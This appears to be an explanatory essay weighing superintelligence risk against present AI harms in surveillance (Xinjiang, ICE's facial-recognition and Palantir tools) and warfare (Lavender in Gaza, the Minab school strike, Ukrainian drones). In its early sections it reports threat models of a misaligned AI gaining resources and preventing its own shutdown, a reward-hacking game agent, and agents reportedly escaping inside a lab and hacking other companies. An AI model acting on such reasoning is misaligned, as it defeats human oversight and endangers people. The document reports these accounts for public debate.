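# Whether AI-enabled surveillance and military use deserve more attention than superintelligence risk

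## What is being compared, and who says what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps governments watch people, armies pick targets, and employers direct workers or replace them. Some of the people who build it warn that a far more capable future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and journalists have argued in public over which of these dangers should take priority, and the argument intensified again in the autumn of 2026.

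One side of the comparison is present harms, which AI already causes or contributes to. Those considered here are surveillance, military use and economic disruption. AI-enabled surveillance is the use of AI to identify, track, read or sort people from data about them, at a scale human watchers could not reach. Military use includes decision-support systems, which suggest targets or assessments to a person who makes the final decision, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan points to the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm monitors and dictates, and to the Palestinian whose neighbourhood automated weapons systems target.

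The other side is superintelligence risk, the risk that people permanently lose control to a superintelligence or are killed by one. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system is publicly known to exist. Superintelligence risk is one kind of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

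### How a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe

The usual account of superintelligence risk begins with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an agent trained to play a racing game. Developers rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning, but it learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This is harmless in a game. But suppose developers build a system good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each version designing a better one faster than people could, and the result is far more capable than they are but has a slightly wrong goal. More resources would help it towards almost any goal, and it would fail if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to acquire resources and stop people from interfering,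 even if it did not hate them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows this argument to human extinction. Kaveh's *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), which disputes the scenario, summarises it as a superintelligence killing all humans in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. How well each step of the argument holds up is a separate, large question.

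### Four kinds of attention

People on both sides complain about where "attention" goes, and they use the word to mean at least four things. The first is public concern, or what people worry about and tell pollsters. The second is how scientists choose to spend their research time. The third is the money donors and governments spend to address a danger, not counting investment in AI companies. The fourth is law-making, which here includes statutes, executive orders and agreements between officials and companies.

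Public concern about AI can rise without lawmakers responding. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an essay for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of roughly 2,300 people, dated 9 September 2026. It found that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, while 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Franzen notes that a think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. One commentator saw a year's worth of change in attitudes in a single week. In the same weeks, as public concern jumped, President Trump and the Speaker of the House dismissed the warnings.

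The complaints differ in the same way. O'Sullivan's is partly that philanthropists fund work on superintelligence and young researchers, he argues, follow the money and prestige. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) estimates that people who warn of extinction have received perhaps a billion dollars in funding. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) worries about law-making. His example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023. These applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies avoided commitments on the products they were selling.

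All three writers suspect crowding out, which happens when one problem receives less concern, money, research or law-making because another receives more. Whether it happens is an empirical question, and the answer could differ among these four.

### How the dispute became public

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs, but its most striking questions were whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk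 losing control of civilisation.

The first item in the letter's reference list was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, its four listed authors rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), published by Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to the rest as hype about imagined minds. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also warned that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They wanted companies to disclose their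 training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out, and they wanted the people most affected, including gig workers and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Two months later, on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), the Center for AI Safety's much shorter *Statement on AI Risk* declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics could ask why these executives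 were warning about something they were racing to build.

The journal *Nature* replied about a month later with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering, and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms attract investment and fend off regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) made the editorial his main target in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In his view, *Nature* had set the concern aside without nearly enough expertise to show that the probability was low enough.

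### What has changed since

Public discussion of existential risk from AI faded for a while. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes a public that "moved on" and began using AI to plan birthday parties. Brookings reports, with approval, that policymakers also turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two international meetings focused on AI safety.

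The warnings returned with a book in September 2025 and a petition the following month, both discussed below. The evidence has changed since then. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Most of the recent statements quoted below date from roughly the two weeks after that.

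The camps have not grown much closer. In November the blogger alex wennerberg described, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), how the audience at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx laughed when wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other.

"Near-term against long-term" no longer describes the dispute well in 2026, because forecasts of superintelligence have shortened. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects an AI able to match a laboratory's human researchers during 2027, according to wennerberg. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but adds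 that they might not. If forecasts like these are even roughly right, a law that takes three years to pass may come too late for the "long-term" problem. A distinction drawn in 2014 by the physicist Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers is still useful. They wrote, as quoted by Brookings, that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. People mostly do control the AI involved in the present harms, and use it on other people, whereas in the superintelligence case nobody has control.

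### Four positions

People who would put present harms first give different reasons. Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks because general intelligence looked remote, though someone must eventually face the existential problem. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026, Jurkovic could cite an assessment by METR, an evaluation group, of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, so the Brookings argument now needs either a different premise or an updated timeline.

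O'Sullivan argues that, whenever superintelligence might arrive, talk of it turns questions about corporate accountability and displaced workers into abstract puzzles, and lets the companies present themselves as protectors against a danger they are creating. He grants that the abstract work clarified some real questions about control. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, agrees that such talk is a distraction, and Marcus holds that a decade of extinction talk has mainly made the leading laboratories richer and more powerful. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but doubts that it would lead to annihilation.

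Franzen's third reason bears most directly on surveillance and war. He believes that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs to fight back with. He is far more afraid of "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". He still sees great value in political agreements and industry cooperation on AI safety.

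The best-known case for putting superintelligence first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the core claim that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The claim applies to any company or country that builds it using "anything remotely like current techniques" (the book, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). On this view, the danger has to be dealt with before others because it would end every other project.

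A much broader group signed the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatories, including Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) asks governments to act on that demand now rather than wait for another warning shot.

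Other writers refuse to rank the two. Price asks why anyone should not care about both kinds of risk, since the same governance has to deal with both, and he thinks scarce time and money are a reason to address them together. Two doctoral researchers, Brauner and Chan (2023), made a similar argument in Time in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, did too, though less noticeably. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director Dan Hendrycks wanted governments to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use.

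The last position is that there is only one problem, because the harms share a cause, usually the unaccountable power of a few companies. A remedy for one would therefore also remedy the other. The anonymous summary of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that, whether or not AI ends humanity, it risks many kinds of catastrophe, and private firms should not have such power over the future. The subheading of the Time article by Brauner and Chan leans toward this view, suggesting that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. In practice, this position differs from caring about two separate problems, which would require a government to divide its inspectors and budget between them. A government that sees a single problem will look first for rules that bind the companies whatever their products do.

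Some of the old opponents now share a concern about the concentration of power. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues criticised the pause letter for ignoring it, among other harms. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that letter, published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" with a broad coalition. The declaration's summary warns of companies replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

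## What harm does AI-enabled surveillance do now?

Watching a whole population used to take more people than a government could spare. AI reduces the number of people needed at several steps in a process that starts with collecting data and can end with an officer visiting someone's home. Most of the harm comes when officials act on the results, or when people change what they say and do because officials might act.

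### From data to action

Much of the data comes from ordinary life. Governments take visa photographs, record border crossings, and buy much of the rest. For example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, is to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for data it wants to feed into a system from Palantir, a data-analysis company (Cox, 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*).

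Software then works out which records belong to the same person by comparing names, birth dates, addresses and number plates, allowing for misspellings and house moves. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, has run a platform of this kind, the Automated Targeting System, for about two decades. It draws on more than a dozen federal systems and on commercial data such as licence-plate readings, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, and three individuals filed against DHS in July.

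Facial recognition software can search for a person whose name is unknown. A neural network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares the new list with stored ones, and someone has to set how similar two lists must be to count as a match. A looser threshold returns more strangers but is less likely to miss the right person. Voice recognition works in much the same way.

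The newest step is using language models to read what people say and write. A keyword search finds only the people who use the keyword, whereas a language model can answer questions about what people meant. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) gives the examples of finding everyone who is planning to attend a protest and finding a person's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets to. DHS already lists tip processing and social media analysis among its law-enforcement uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

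The system then flags some people, either by a fixed rule, such as "has visited this country", or by a score. Finally, an official decides what to do about each flag. The amount of checking between the flag and the decision matters at least as much as the quality of the software.

### What AI does to the cost

Suppose a government intercepts one billion messages a day. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take about 350,000 analysts.

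A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 50 tokens a message, the day's traffic comes to 50 billion tokens. Prices vary widely between models, but at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, processing that traffic would cost $50,000 a day. At ten cents it would cost $5,000, and at $10 it would cost $500,000. Paying 350,000 analysts even $100 a day each would cost $35 million, 70 times the highest of these figures. These estimates leave out interception, the instructions sent with each batch of messages, and the model's output. Including them could multiply the bill several times, but it would still be small for a state.

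### Why accurate systems flag the wrong people

Cheap screening makes it tempting to screen everyone. Suppose a population of 10 million contains 1,000 real suspects, and a system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real suspects (1,000) | 990 | 10 |
| Everyone else (9,999,000) | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |

Of the 10,989 people on the resulting list, 990 (9%) are suspects. Innocent people outnumber suspects by almost 10,000 to one, so a tiny false-alarm rate puts far more innocent people than suspects on the list, even if the system detects nearly every suspect. For half the people on the list to be suspects, the false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%.

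A defender of screening can fairly point out from the same table that one person in 10,000 was a suspect before the search, compared with one in eleven of those flagged. Most of the 10,000 innocent people flagged may never notice if the police follow up by quietly checking some records, but arresting everyone on the list would mean arresting all 10,000 of them to catch 990 suspects. The example also assumes that a "suspect" is someone suspected of a crime.

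### Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch reports that since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, a region in western China, to mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement. Credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million.

One of the main surveillance systems in Xinjiang is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing programme that officials access through a phone app. Researchers took the app apart between January 2018 and February 2019 to see how it worked, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019). A list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture was later leaked. The platform had apparently flagged these people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China*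 (2020). Many of the reasons were lawful everyday acts. South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* mentions travel and personal relationships, and quotes Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who called the technology a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

It is uncertain how much of this harm is due to AI. Officials made the final decisions, and a rule that flags people for travelling does not need sophisticated software. The government could have detained people on a vast scale without the platform, as other governments did in the twentieth century. The platform made it easier to sort through millions of people and gave officials an apparent reason to detain those it flagged. Greater accuracy would not have helped people who were detained for travelling abroad.

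### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The American case is more recent, and lawsuits, records requests and leaks have made parts of it unusually visible. Palantir won a contract of almost $30 million in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, which ICE wanted partly for "targeting and enforcement prioritization", according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*.

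Another Palantir tool, ELITE, helps agents choose where to go. According to internal ICE materials summarised in *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile a dossier on each person and score how likely it is that their address is current. Later reporting and sworn testimony from an officer indicate that agents also use it to find "target rich" areas. DHS describes ELITE as a source of "normalized address data" that is not supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description keeps it out of the "high impact" category, where stricter rules apply. The public still has no information on how accurate the scores are or how much human review there is. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE let new recruits use ELITE before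 they had passed background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires.

Agents also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. They have used it since May 2025, according to FedScoop. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot decline a scan and that DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, whether or not the person is a citizen.

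A database of that size makes the false-alarm problem worse. If the software wrongly accepted one comparison in a million, a single search through 1.2 billion images would return about 1,200 wrong matches. Developers can tighten the threshold or show only the closest match, but if the database has no photograph of the person, the closest match will be someone else.

ICE's facial recognition app has made documented mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports an official's testimony that agents scanned a detained woman and got two different names, both wrong. ICE nevertheless calls a match "definitive". According to Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app indicates that the person is an alien.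 In the terms of the worked example, ICE has removed the check between the flag and the arrest. By contrast, Customs and Border Protection, the sister agency that developed the app, checks identity documents when there is an issue with a match, as EPIC (2025) pointed out in a joint letter with other groups.

People can be made to submit to a face scan even when the result works in their favour. 404 Media's *How a US Citizen Was Scanned With ICE's Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents stopped Jesus Gutiérrez, 23, as he walked home from a gym in Chicago. He told them he was a US citizen, but they let him go only after scanning his face.

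The government has also turned these tools on its critics. EPIC's three co-plaintiffs had been observing immigration agents in public. They allege in their lawsuit that agents recorded them, photographing faces or number plates, and that DHS kept the records and retaliated, including by cancelling their Trusted Traveler status, which speeds people through airports. In June 2026, DHS secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged to Congress that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and had identified people at protests in Oregon and New Jersey, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). The administration denies keeping a database of protesters. A 2023 directive had forbidden DHS to use face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, but EPIC says the department withdrew the directive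 in February 2025.

Local police are getting the technology too. A similar app compares the faces of people they stop with more than 250 million government records, and either directs the officer not to detain the person or gives a code to get more information from ICE. More than a thousand agencies could get the app, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026).

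### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Critics of these programmes say that people who expect to be identified will stay at home. The best attempt to test this is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China. It uses 9,267 news-based records of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and nearly three million government procurement contracts. It identifies the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition firms, and follows each prefecture quarter by quarter.

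Unrest does raise purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity normally varies), its purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's averages, that is roughly 0.7 of an extra contract for about 18 extra incidents. The typical prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else might explain the link, such as a booming economy that produces both grievances and bigger police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Weather should affect police purchases only through its effect on protest. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

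It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduce protest, because the places that buy the most had the most unrest to begin with. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, comparing how much favourable conditions increased protest in prefectures that had already built up a lot of police AI and in those that had little. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on protest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone had no detectable effect.

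AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference. That counts against the idea that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests. But prefectures did not get AI at random, and those that bought more may also have cracked down in ways the data do not capture. The one-quarter figure is also statistically weaker than the finding on purchases. It is significant only at the 10% level in the baseline analysis, though its significance is stronger in some versions with more controls. Beraja and colleagues do not suggest that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition probably suppresses some protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

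A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs, so the saving in labour shows up in actual hiring. The firms gained as well. Within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, including commercial ones, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle that could entrench an autocracy, although entrenching a government for a while is much less serious than making a dictatorship permanent.

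Democracies as well as autocracies buy AI surveillance technology. For their export data, Beraja and colleagues used a Carnegie Endowment bibliography that covers government purchases of the technology in 75 countries. One entry, from 2020, is about Israeli technology in Brazil. According to its headline, "digital intelligence" helped the federal police seize millions in assets from drug smugglers. A purchase is weak evidence of harm, and most people would welcome the result reported here. Private companies also use the technology. An adviser on AI governance says in TechRadar's *'Mass surveillance isn’t just viable, it already happens'* that supermarket facial-recognition systems in Britain have misidentified people.

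### Why nobody has a total

Detentions are the easiest part of the harm to count, but measuring AI's contribution would require knowing which detainees the authorities would have left alone without the software. ICE arrested immigrants before it had ELITE, and Chinese officials had other ways of choosing whom to send to a camp.

Fear and silence are even harder to measure. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes possible systems that notice every broken rule, down to littering and jaywalking, and fine people on the spot. It argues that, at scale, these systems would have a chilling effect on democracy and social progress as well as on personal freedom. This prediction is plausible, but no dataset records the people who decide not to go to a march. The missing protests in *AI-tocracy* are the closest thing to a measurement,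 but it is impossible to tell whether people stayed away out of fear or because the police had already found the organisers. Surveillance can also work as a threat without any arrests. EPIC's complaint describes agents who led American observers back to the observers' own homes without ever having spoken to them.

Some of the harm may come later. DHS can keep ordinary records for 15 years and, according to EPIC, information on people it matches to a watchlist for 75 years. Future officials will decide how to use a photograph that an agent takes today.

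### What defenders say the systems prevent

South China Morning Post's *China using big data as repression tool in restive Xinjiang region* reports that the Chinese government presents its campaign in Xinjiang as a fight against violent terrorism, and that its security officials say the region harbours separatists. DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties. The stated purposes of the Automated Targeting System include preventing terrorism and enforcing border and trade law. Anyone who thinks a government is entitled to remove people who are in the country unlawfully has a reason to want it to find the right address, at least so that it doesn't target their neighbours by mistake.

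These statements include no figures for crimes or attacks prevented. Defenders could reply that critics face a similar difficulty, since attacks that never happened and speeches that nobody gave are both hard to observe. But a government that runs a system can measure some things its critics cannot, such as how often the software returns the wrong name and what happens to the person afterwards. According to MeriTalk, DHS's own inventory states that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models behind the Mobile Fortify app.

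## What has AI done in war so far?

Armed forces, like immigration agencies, use AI to pick out people or places for an official to act on. In war, that action may be a bombing, and a mistake cannot be corrected by releasing the person, as it can after a wrongful detention.

### Where a person can still stop an attack

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in how late a person can intervene. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists six phases in American targeting: a commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match them with weapons, the commander decides, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage. A decision-support system is used before the commander decides, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the individual target afterward.

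| Stage | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Software suggests a person or place, and analysts can reject it | People choose only the area, the time and the type of target |
| Checking it | Analysts and military lawyers can remove it from the list | Nobody checks the individual target |
| Deciding | A commander approves or refuses the strike | A commander decides whether to activate the weapon |
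| Attacking | A crew can hold fire until launch | A person can intervene only if the weapon has a working radio link and accepts an order to abort |

The people in the middle column protect civilians only if they have the time and information to refuse. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

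Errors can also build up before anyone sees a suggestion. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how militaries chain several algorithms together, each using another's output. If four algorithms in a row were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time.

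For each case below, it helps to ask whether anyone used AI, whether its output caused the error, and whether a slower process run by people would have avoided it.

### Lavender in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used software called Lavender to mark men in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *'Lavender'* (2024), drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software used data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to score most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. Sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often raised a person's score. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

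The number of people flagged depended on where the army set the threshold, as it does in facial recognition. One source said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom this source did not consider militants. Software trained this way will flag other people who behave like civil servants.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% belonged to the armed groups, and approved the lists for general use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Another program signalled when a marked man had entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family. Commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior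 militant.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it had no AI system that identified militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot test the 90% figure. In both accounts a person approved every attack, but the accounts differ on how much that person examined.

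If the officers are right, AI output led the army to attack people who were not militants. A slower process would have spared many of them. Spending an hour on each name instead of 20 seconds, 100 officers working eight-hour shifts could have checked the whole list in about 46 days, so the length of the list did not force the army to make such brief checks. But even if Lavender had made no mistakes, the families would still have died, because commanders chose to bomb homes and set a high limit on civilian deaths.

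### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final figure is 156. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

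The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still coded the building as a military site. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reportedly used that code to create coordinates without checking that it was current.

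At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst flagged it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

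The databases also gave senior commanders a broader warning that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but the commanders bypassed these alerts, according to CNN's sources (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

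AI played a large part in the campaign against Iran as a whole. The main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir decision-support system that grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month.

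Maven also contains Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes its work as scanning and summarising documents.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame people for the strike. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list compiled by people for years, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the attack. The sources think AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search was enough to find the school. Officials have also said AI was unlikely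 to be the cause, according to Just Security.

A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 gave AI a larger role. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration under a headline that overstates the findings. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official in that field reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its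 deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The military used AI to prepare the target lists, but people had applied the false label years earlier. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI contributed because staff relied on it for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. Just Security adds that software that took in the old label without verifying it could have made the label seem backed by analysis when it was not.

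More time alone might not have saved the school, since people had already gone over the entry several times without correcting it. Comparing the entry with a recent satellite picture almost certainly would have. American doctrine includes an optional step for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI, as when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. In 2026 Maven made it possible to prepare an enormous opening assault very quickly, and commanders who wanted that speed had a reason to skip the checks.

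The official findings could settle much of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command has held it since. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the in-depth review that almost always follows a notable strike, according to Cohen. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an American intelligence warning, and when the report would come out. O'Connor found the report still unpublished on 26 November.

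### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, software now controls the last seconds of some drone attacks. Pilots steer small explosive drones by video, but jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle in the picture while the link still works. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

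*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but a gain that large would explain why both the Ukrainian and Russian armies want the technology.

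A drone of this kind is not quite an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target. But if the link fails and a civilian then walks up to the vehicle, the pilot can't call off the attack. Adding a program that recognises tanks or guns would let the drone choose its target too, and weapons that do so are the subject of long-running talks in Geneva. But Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because so much equipment is camouflaged.

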